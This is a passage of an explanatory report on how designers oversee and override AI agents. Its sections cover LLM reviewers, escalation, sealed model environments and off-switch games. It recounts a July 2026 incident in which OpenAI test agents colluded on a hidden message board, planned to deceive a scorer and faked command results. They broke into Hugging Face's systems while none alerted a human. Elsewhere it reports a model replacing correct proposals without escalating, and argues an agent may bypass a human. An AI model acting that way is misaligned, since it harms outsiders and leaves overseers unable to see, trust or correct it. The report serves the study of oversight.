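The form always asked for a recommendation, which may have pushed the reviewers to change the proposals. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating the case.

Qwen now kept all 48 of the best proposals, all 48 of the second-rate ones, and 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all of the best proposals with worse ones, and three of the replacements broke the first duty. It made 47 of the 48 violating proposals compliant. It also improved 30 of the second-rate proposals to the best option but turned five others into violations. On compliant proposals, Mistral's r was 62.5% and its c was 100%, which gives a break-even point of 38.5%. Qwen's r and c were both zero because it changed no compliant proposals. Permission to leave a decision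 alone made Qwen too passive and didn't restrain Mistral.

Neither model escalated a case in 288 reviews. They were instructed to escalate when they could not verify the comparison, and the tasks contained all the necessary figures, so a careful reviewer might have had no reason to. But Mistral was wrong about all 48 of the best proposals and still didn't escalate. A designer who relies on a model to call a human when it is unsure should first test whether the model ever escalates.

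Asking for more evidence did not reliably help either. When the form also required the total distance for the recommended policy, Mistral found the best option in 34 cases instead of 24. But the share of violating proposals that it made compliant fell from 100% to about 85%, partly because 38 of its 288 longer forms were unreadable.

Like the stock exchanges' fixed thresholds for cancelling trades, the gate lets the overrider act only on a fact that others can check. It works best for limits such as a budget, which a program can verify. If the designer has left something out of the first duty, the gate also stops a reviewer who notices the omission from acting on it. In these experiments, a program could have calculated the best option without any reviewer, which is seldom possible in practice.

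Both of Ali's reviewers were language models, so the results apply to human designers only by analogy. The gate's rule would also protect correct decisions from a human reviewer, but the measured values of r and c do not carry over. A person might be far less inclined than Mistral to replace a good decision, and might know something the task omits. A nurse who sees a patient reacting badly to a drug has good grounds to intervene, but a gate that accepts only breaches of the dosage table would block her. Ali suggests an arrangement, so far untested, in which a reviewer acts alone on violations that a program can verify and other proposed changes go to a vote, a human or a more resource-intensive check.

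### Calling in humans only when the agents cannot settle a case

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes how disputes escalate in a knowledge base that agents write and review together. A new entry goes live if no agent objects within a few hours. If an agent does object, the agents vote, and the votes of those with better records count for more. If the vote is unclear, an experienced agent or a panel of them examines whether the process was fair and makes a binding decision. The software freezes the entry and asks a human administrator to review it only if somebody contests that decision. If one case in ten moved up at each step, 1,000 new entries would lead to 100 votes, ten arbitrations and one human review.

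Agents that make random errors, such as duplicate submissions, probably have a software fault, so the protocol quarantines them. Their votes count for less and their entries go to a low-priority queue, but they receive no penalties while their operator has time to repair them. If the operator doesn't repair them in time, they face the same sanctions as deliberate offenders, which range from a warning to limits on activity to a ban. For the more severe sanctions, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and let it resume. The software has to enforce the limits itself because many agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning would not change their behaviour.

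This requires much less of humans than case-by-case review. An operator needs to know that an agent has a pattern of faults, but not what was wrong with each entry. The agent's influence is already limited by the time the operator reads the notice, so a slow reply does less damage.

Johnson has tested only part of the scheme, in a simulation with 100 agents that followed programmed behaviours and were not language models. With many hostile agents in the group, 80.7% of the accepted entries were good, compared with 74.0% under a simple majority vote. Hiding votes until voting closed was the most useful single feature, adding more than eight percentage points. Part of that gain comes from how the simulation was set up, because one agent in ten always copied the voter with the highest reputation if it could see the vote.

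The simulation included no arbitration or human administrators, and Johnson reports that no agent reached even the lowest sanction. That is hard to reconcile with the results, which list 3% to 7% of honest or faulty agents as wrongly sanctioned. Either way, the notices to operators remain untested, and nobody knows how many cases would reach a human.

Escalation also depends on disagreement, so it misses errors that all the agents share, like those of the lift robots in the glare. In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If a single dissenting model were enough to call in a human, the human would receive the other 681 items, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. That would be a heavy workload, and the human would still see none of the remaining 29 errors unless they also sampled the undisputed cases.

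## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The designers in the earlier cases at least knew that their agents were making decisions together. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had full authority to stop all of these agents, but it did not begin to do so until six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

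### How separate tests became a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit a given software flaw. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

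Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its August 2026 technical report that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents on a server they all used to install software, and started leaving notes there.

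The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the following days trying to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

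OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Their errors were correlated because nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper. Adding agents therefore increased the work done on the plan but made the group little more likely to question its premise.

| Date | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
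| 12 May | During training, one leaves a note asking others for a missing file, and a first message board develops | Does not notice |
| Late May | Reach the internet without permission | A team sees some of this activity and use of the board |
| 27 June | Probe the research network | After an alert, on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overload the software server until it fails | Pauses some tests, rebuilds the server, which erases the board, and restarts the tests |
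| 8 July | Set up new boards | Does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th | Does not notice |
| 17 July | Are still active inside OpenAI's systems | Contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Gain control of a research cluster | Receives an alert and begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Traces the attack to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and then the public |
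| 23–29 July | | Shuts down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

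### Whether the group could restrain itself

The agents soon developed rules for working together. They assigned one another tasks, named an "owner" for each shared file or project, and posted HOLD, STOP or VETO to make others wait or give up a plan. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent.

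These rules sometimes worked well. When one agent's file disappeared and the agent didn't respond, a teammate with a copy hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. The teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes to a riskier proposal, then took the silence as consent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had issued an order. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose.

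The rules mostly protected the group's work from its own members and did little to protect anyone outside the group. During the attack, one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy private data from Hugging Face, and they discussed whether to wait for its signal. Another agent, which had obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that no hold applied to the credentials and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. A third stopped because it thought its next step would cause unauthorised harm, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

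In one case, a veto did protect an outsider. An agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and invited the other agents to consent or object. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving something away), and the first agent dropped the idea. However, none of the agents vetoed its plan to send the email from a computer they had broken into.

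A few agents refused to take part, but of 533 that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read show that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent explained its decision to go on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early coverage had not established whether the agents understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

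No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. The agents in the experiments on policing one another were given a reporting system, but these agents knew of none and didn't look for one. Their failure to alert a human therefore doesn't show what they would have done with such a system.

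On this evidence, a group of agents can restrain its members' tactics without questioning their shared aim. But Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than people could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of the model had also taken part in the attack. Their examples may therefore make the agents look more orderly and better intentioned than they were.

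The 90% participation rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would join such an attack, because it comes from one developer's persistent research model, working with reduced safeguards on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI reports that in later experiments with ExploitGym, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

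### Authority without sight

Hugging Face could see the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems, after which they turned back to OpenAI's. OpenAI, which had authority over the agents, didn't see the attack. The largest drop in the agents' activity may not have been anyone's decision. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was.

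OpenAI was not completely blind, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the failure as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on, and these are different problems. For an override to prevent harm, somebody has to see a sign of trouble, judge correctly that it calls for action, and act in time. If s, j and t are the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones have, the share of errors that the override corrects is

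r = s × j × t

The designer's formal authority affects only the last step. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the override corrects just over half of the errors. If nobody notices the errors, none are corrected, even if the designer has full authority.

Each step failed at OpenAI at some point. On 27 June, staff knew that the agents were using an improvised message board but misjudged the activity and advised letting the test continue. On 5 July, responders addressed the wrong problem. The leaders in charge were unaware of the board or of its significance, so their teams treated the incident as a security flaw, repaired the server and restarted the tests. They had no procedure for an unauthorised group of agents because they did not know that one existed.

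The repair erased the agents' messages but did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and the research model had trained while the first board existed. Its agents were communicating again within a day of the restart. Stopping the test on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the attack, unless OpenAI had also understood why the agents were writing to one another.

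From 8 July until the alert on 19 July, the main failure was that OpenAI did not see what its test agents were doing. It already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The company used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alert finally came at 12:03 on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running code in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A designer that intends to halt a group also has to know where all its members are running, and OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down one remaining version of the research model.

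This account of detection and response comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover its safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies, and allowed it to remove non-public information from their report. They say they stand by their conclusions and that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions.

### What OpenAI changed, and what the pauses cost

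OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule also covers other tool use. The monitors look for signs such as deception, cheating and attempts to bypass security. A severe alert pages staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

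The 30-minute rule may matter more than the extra monitoring because it would stop a test unless somebody could show that the alarm was false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, and is building tools that halt every test of a given type at once. It wants these tools to work even if nobody answers the alert, which would replace the human decision with a pre-set rule.

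OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors knowing about this incident, so detecting it is an easy test. A new kind of misbehaviour might look different. False alarms could also overwhelm staff, as the cars' questions did at Waymo.

Agents may also falsify what the monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, which all appeared to be small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are compatible only if the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, a designer needs at least one record that the agents can't alter.

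The halts became much broader after the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says these measures took substantial engineering effort and brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Halting one test in June would presumably have been much less disruptive, but the staff who could have recommended it did not yet understand what they were seeing.

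## Decisions on data that no human may see

OpenAI could read its agents' messages once it knew where to look. Some designers instead build systems in which nobody, including themselves, can read the information behind a decision. Rival hospitals may want to learn whether a drug harms patients without showing one another their records, and voters may want a result without anyone learning how they voted. They take part only because their information stays secret. But this secrecy also hides the evidence that anyone considering an override would need to tell a good decision from a bad one.

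### A vote that the voters count themselves

Brandt and Sandholm (2005), in *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, call having a trusted party count a secret vote very weak protection, because it is almost impossible to stop the counter from passing on what they know. They studied how agents could count their own votes by exchanging messages. Under their privacy standard, agents who pool everything they have seen may learn only what follows from the result and their own votes, even if just one or two agents stay outside the pool. This must hold even if the agents have unlimited computing power, so the method can't rely on codes that are merely hard to break.

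It relies instead on a way to add numbers without revealing them. Suppose robots A, B and C, from three courier firms, vote on whether medicines should go first in the queue for a lift. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the robots keep only the last digit of every sum. Each robot splits its vote into three digits. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the sum of all three ends in its vote. It then keeps one digit and sends one to each of the other two robots.

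| | Digit for A | Digit for B | Digit for C | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A votes yes | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B votes no | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| C votes yes | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Each robot publishes | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Robot A now holds 4, 7 and 3, which add up to 14, so it publishes 4. The three published digits add up to 12, and the last digit of that sum, 2, is the number of yes votes. A knows from this total that one of the other robots voted yes, but it can't tell which, because the digits it received are equally likely either way. B can work out that both others voted yes, but only because it knows the total and voted no itself.

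Three robots need six private messages and three announcements. A hundred robots need 9,900 private messages, because each robot sends one to every other, but they still finish in two rounds. With several candidates, each message contains one number per candidate.

No third party holds the votes, so none can inspect them. An outsider who reads the announcements learns only the total, and could change the result only by altering a message or controlling a robot. The robots themselves can cheat more easily. If C publishes 7 instead of 8, the total becomes 1, the proposal fails, and neither A nor B can tell. The proof of privacy assumes that every agent follows the protocol, and Brandt and Sandholm warn that the standard techniques for enforcing this add massive overhead. A manufacturer that writes the robots' software could also have every robot send it a copy of its vote, so each firm still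 has to trust the program its robot runs, even though it no longer has to trust a counter.

Revealing only the winner and not the totals would be better still, but Brandt and Sandholm prove that this is impossible under their standard for all nine common voting methods they examined. For example, if B is certain to vote yes, the proposal fails only if A and C both vote no. If C votes yes, the proposal passes whatever A does, so the messages C sees must not depend on A's vote. Likewise, if A votes yes, the messages A sees must not depend on C's vote. Together, these requirements imply that the messages must look the same when A and C both vote no as when the proposal passes, so the robots would wrongly announce that it had passed.

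The agents therefore have to give something up. They can reveal the candidates' totals one at a time, in random order, and stop as soon as the winner is certain. With ten voters, if the first total revealed is six, that candidate has won and the other totals stay secret. If the candidates are agents, each can learn only its own total, and they can find the winner by counting down. With 100 voters, they ask whether anyone has 100 votes, then 99, and so on. Only the winner's total becomes public, but if that is 40, the count takes 61 rounds. The agents can also accept a weaker standard of privacy. Brandt and Sandholm note that if a majority of agents is trustworthy, a group can compute anything privately, so it could learn the winner and nothing else.

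### Models that read secrets and release a verdict

Adding up votes cannot answer a question such as whether two research groups are working on the same problem. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the trusted third party with a language model, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The participants agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. Each research group loads its list of projects, and the model may answer only yes or no. A regulator could likewise learn whether a company stores passwords unencrypted, without seeing its code.

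One requirement is statelessness, meaning the model keeps nothing from one case to the next, so it can't leak a secret later or treat a participant differently because of earlier dealings. Participants have to trust that the hardware erases its memory. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips didn't ensure this, so operators had to isolate them and cut the power between uses.

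*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains why the ability to forget has value, using the example of a shopkeeper who sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is between 0 and 1, and the shopkeeper considers every amount equally likely. A shopkeeper who remembers a purchase on the first day knows the customer is keen and raises the price on the second. A customer who foresees this sometimes refuses a price they would otherwise accept. This shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day and earns an average total of 0.45 over both days, while one who is known to forget charges 0.5 each day and earns an average total of 0.5. Forgetting could also help someone sell information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but no longer needs to buy it afterward. A sealed model could inspect it for the buyer and forget it if there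 is no deal.

These results are theoretical, with no experimental support, and they depend on the other side being able to verify the forgetting. A designer who kept a backup copy to review decisions later would undo the benefit, since the shopkeeper could consult it too.

Limits on output are the most direct protection, because a single yes or no reveals very little, but a series of answers can reveal much more. Someone who can ask whether a secret number is above any chosen value can find it among a million possibilities with 20 questions, by halving the range each time. A stateless model can't keep track of how many questions it has answered, so something outside the model has to enforce a limit, and participants have to trust that as well.

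They also have to trust the model's ability. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. Each point had one of three colours, and the model had to judge whether every pair of linked points had different colours. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct ones. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colourings were correct, so a program that approved every colouring would have been right about twice as often. Much stronger models have appeared since, and even this one did better when it wrote code to check the colouring instead of judging it directly. But participants can't tell a poor verdict from a good one when the system is sealed, so they would need such tests before relying on any model.

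#### What the hardware can prove

Sealed systems usually run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip proves what is running there through a procedure called attestation. It calculates a fingerprint of the program, a number that changes if anything in the program changes. It then uses a secret key built into the hardware to sign the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the participant, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one.

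*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a working system of this kind. Its signatures cover the model, each private input, the prompt and the answer, so participants can confirm that this model produced this answer from these inputs. The signatures don't show that the answer is right. Participants also have to trust the chip manufacturers, in this case Intel and Nvidia, and anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could vouch for a false system. Full attestation also generally requires an open model, which attackers can study at leisure to find inputs that fool it, as Shumailov and colleagues point out.

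Sealing the hardware doesn't protect secrets that the model repeats in its answers. Duddu and He therefore trained their models to resist requests for sensitive details. A second model, the monitor, checks every answer, and a third rewrites any that the monitor flags. They tested this with three open models on three tasks, using hostile requests optimised to extract secrets. The ranges below cover the three models.

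| Task | Answers that leaked secrets, no defences | With all defences | Answer quality (0 to 1), no defences | With all defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a private document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Find what several private sets have in common | 49–100% | 2–4% | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Answer questions from a private database | 80–100% | 0–3% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 |

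The defences prevent most leaks and usually reduce quality only slightly, although one model's quality score on the second task fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They are slow, however. For the first task, an undefended answer takes two to three seconds, the monitor adds about nine, and a rewrite adds another 29. Attestation adds less than 0.2% to the running time, after about a minute at the start to fingerprint the model. Purely cryptographic methods are far slower. One that Duddu and He cite needs about five minutes for each token (a word or part of one) from a model of similar size.

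In the database task, the computer's owner can see which encrypted records the program fetches, so the sealed model reads every record in a fixed order. This cut an observer's success rate at picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But the work grows with the size of the database, and Duddu and He consider it prohibitive beyond 100,000 records.

The true leak rates are probably higher than the table suggests. Software decided which details counted as sensitive, and nobody counted leaks of details it missed. The same model, Qwen3-8B, served as the monitor and judged whether an answer gave a secret away indirectly. If it fails to recognise a disguised secret in one role, it will often fail in the other. A search for word-for-word leaks, which didn't depend on that model, also found rates of 4% or less under attack. Duddu and He leave out side channels, which are clues such as power use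 that let an attacker infer what happens inside a chip. The one exception is the time an answer takes, which they hide by having the model always produce the same amount of text.

#### Personal models in a sealed box

Sealed environments could also let people govern an organisation using information they may not see. The talk *ai with us* imagines an "LLM shadow of yourself" that goes into a box and sees secret information from other people and from the organisation. A member could then have a say in a complaint about a colleague, for example, without learning the details. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain made a related proposal in February 2026, that personal agents trained on their users' past actions vote for them in organisations run through software. BeTrueCore is not a neutral source, because it promotes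 a competing design in which people vote for themselves.

Such a model might misjudge what its owner would have wanted, and the owner couldn't check, because no human may see the evidence. Somebody might also manipulate the model. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, describes a demonstration that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. Buterin responded that people would try to manipulate any AI that allocates funds. He preferred open models whose work a human jury can check, but a jury would need to see the cases to do that.

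### Why a secret override drives participants away

A designer who can't see the data has no way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose the designer reverses a share f of all yes-or-no verdicts without any information about the cases. The override then corrects a share f of the wrong verdicts and spoils the same share of the right ones. If the system is right with probability a, accuracy changes by

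f(1 − 2a)

which is negative for any system that is right more than half the time. To do better, the designer needs either the data or some relevant knowledge from outside.

If the designer keeps a way to read the data, participants no longer have the secrecy they were promised. Even if the designer never looks, an override that works in secret is a problem because participants have to consider what the designer would gain by using it. Economists have studied this problem in auctions. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls a set of rules credible if the person who runs the auction cannot profitably break them without at least one participant noticing.

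In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This gives bidders a reason to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but the seller can claim that the second bid was $99, and the winner can't disprove it because the other bids are secret. Bidders who expect this will bid less than the item is worth to them, which the second-price rule was meant to prevent.

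Other formats avoid this problem but have drawbacks. If the winner pays their own bid, the seller has nothing to misreport, but bidders have a reason to bid low. In an open auction with rising prices, bidders can bid honestly by staying in until the price reaches the most they would pay, and a seller who invents another bid risks losing the sale, but the auction takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove, under standard assumptions, that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have at most two of three properties: a single round of sealed bids, a reason to bid honestly, and credibility.

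A designer who secretly overrides a decision is in the same position as the seller in the second-price auction, because the rule that hides participants' information from one another also prevents them from noticing the change. Participants then have reason to distort what they submit or to stay away, as market makers did when they feared unpredictable cancellations. Schlegel and Sun suggest sealed hardware as a remedy, since an auctioneer that provably deletes the losing bids can't exploit them, although it also can't use them to correct an honest mistake.

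An override that everyone can see is much less harmful than a hidden one. If participants learn that the designer has stopped a decision, they can ask for an explanation or leave, even if the designer can't reveal the data.

### When an agent should defer to someone who knows less

The designer could also let the agent decide when to involve a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent would have reason to do so. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, and the human knows.

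Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is 2, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits for the human, who allows the plan only if it is good, the average is 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. If the human is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e on average, which is better than going ahead only if e is below 40%. A robot already certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting.

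The human in this game knows everything that matters, which a sealed system prevents. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) remove that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the agent each know things that the other doesn't. Suppose a sealed model reads several hospitals' records and recommends whether to withdraw a drug. The model knows whether the evidence of harm is strong or weak. A health official can't see the records but knows whether a substitute is in stock. The four combinations are equally likely, and both the model and the official want the best result for patients. The table shows how much patients gain from withdrawing the drug rather than leaving it on sale.

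| | Substitute in stock | No substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of harm | +10 | +4 |
| Weak evidence of harm | +2 | −12 |

If the model always asks, the official withdraws the drug when there is a substitute, for an average gain of 6. Without a substitute, withdrawing the drug would average −4, so the official refuses. Over all four situations, the gain averages 3. If the model never asks and always withdraws the drug, the gain averages 1.

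The best plan is for the model to act alone when the evidence is strong and ask the official when it is weak. The official then knows that being asked means the evidence is weak, and agrees only if there is a substitute. This raises the average to 4, because patients now also benefit when the evidence is strong and there is no substitute, where the official would have refused. So an agent can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, even if their goals are identical.

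If the official could read the records, always asking would also give an average of 4, and the model would have no reason to act alone. The same would hold if the model reported only whether the evidence is strong, which would reveal far less about any patient. Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but it can lead the agent to defer less. For example, if the official told the model whether a substitute was in stock, the model would have nothing left to ask about.

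These games also assume that the agent interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose the model mistakes weak evidence for strong in a share m of the weak cases and then withdraws the drug without asking. Each mistake turns an average gain of 1 into an average loss of 5, so the overall average falls to 4 − 3m. If m is above one-third, patients would be better off if the model always asked. The designer has to know m to choose between the two rules but can't measure it on records that no human may read.

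### Overrides that reveal little or nothing

A designer can keep the power to halt a sealed system without looking inside. This works best when the reason to stop comes from outside the data, such as when the official knows the drug has no substitute. Shumailov and colleagues would let software end a run if it detects an attack, and suggest that the trusted party could have limited authority to refuse certain questions.

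A halt gives no protection when inaction is harmful, as when the drug is dangerous and stays on sale. A designer can also use halts to choose the result, because a language model may answer differently each time it runs. If three verdicts are equally likely, a designer who can stop and restart the system will get the one they want within five runs 87% of the time. To prevent this, the system can publish every halt and require the participants' consent for a restart. But a published halt can reveal a secret if its trigger depends on the data. For example, if the software stops whenever a particular patient's name appears, everyone who sees it stop learns that the name is in the records.

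Another option is to encrypt the records and divide the key among five organisations, so that any three can open a disputed case and give reviewers the evidence they need. Suppose each organisation independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest. The chance that three or more are dishonest is then 0.9%. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being out of reach, there is the same 0.9% chance that too few remain to open the case. Requiring all five organisations cuts the risk of collusion to one in 100,000 but raises the risk that the case cannot be opened to 41%. Organisations under the same government may give way to the same pressure, so the real risk of collusion could be much higher.

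Dividing a key among several keyholders doesn't protect participants if the keyholders agree to open a case in secret, and nobody can make them forget what they read. The Defiant reports that Buterin, while endorsing a private voting protocol called Interfold, hoped that later methods would remove the need for committees of keyholders. Interfold can so far only add up votes, because multiplication takes too much computation.

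The designer can also let past verdicts stand and change the rules for future cases. Attestation makes this unusually safe, because a new model or prompt has a new fingerprint, so participants can see the change and withdraw before they submit anything else. But this doesn't help people harmed by earlier verdicts, and the designer still needs evidence that the rules are bad. Published totals can provide some, but publishing too many can reveal individual outcomes. If a system reports 40 refusals among 100 applicants one day and 41 among 101 the next, anyone who knows who the new applicant is can tell that they were refused.

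Audits on synthetic cases can supply better evidence. The designer invents records with known right answers and runs them through the model, using the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same one. In the drug example, this would estimate m. As with random samples of real decisions, 300 invented cases without a mistake would suggest an error rate below 1% on cases like them. Real cases may differ, though, and an audit covers only the attacks that the auditors thought of. A participant could hide commands in a real record, like those in the calendar invitation, and no human would see them.

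For most sealed systems, synthetic audits combined with published halts and visible rule changes are better than divided keys, because they don't require anyone to open a real record. Divided keys make more sense when a wrong verdict would do more harm than exposing the record, and when participants have agreed in advance to the conditions for opening a case.

A participant who disputes a verdict can also reveal their own record to a reviewer. Duddu and He's system signs a fingerprint of every input, so the reviewer could confirm that the model received that record. If the verdict also depended on other people's records, the reviewer would need those people's consent too.
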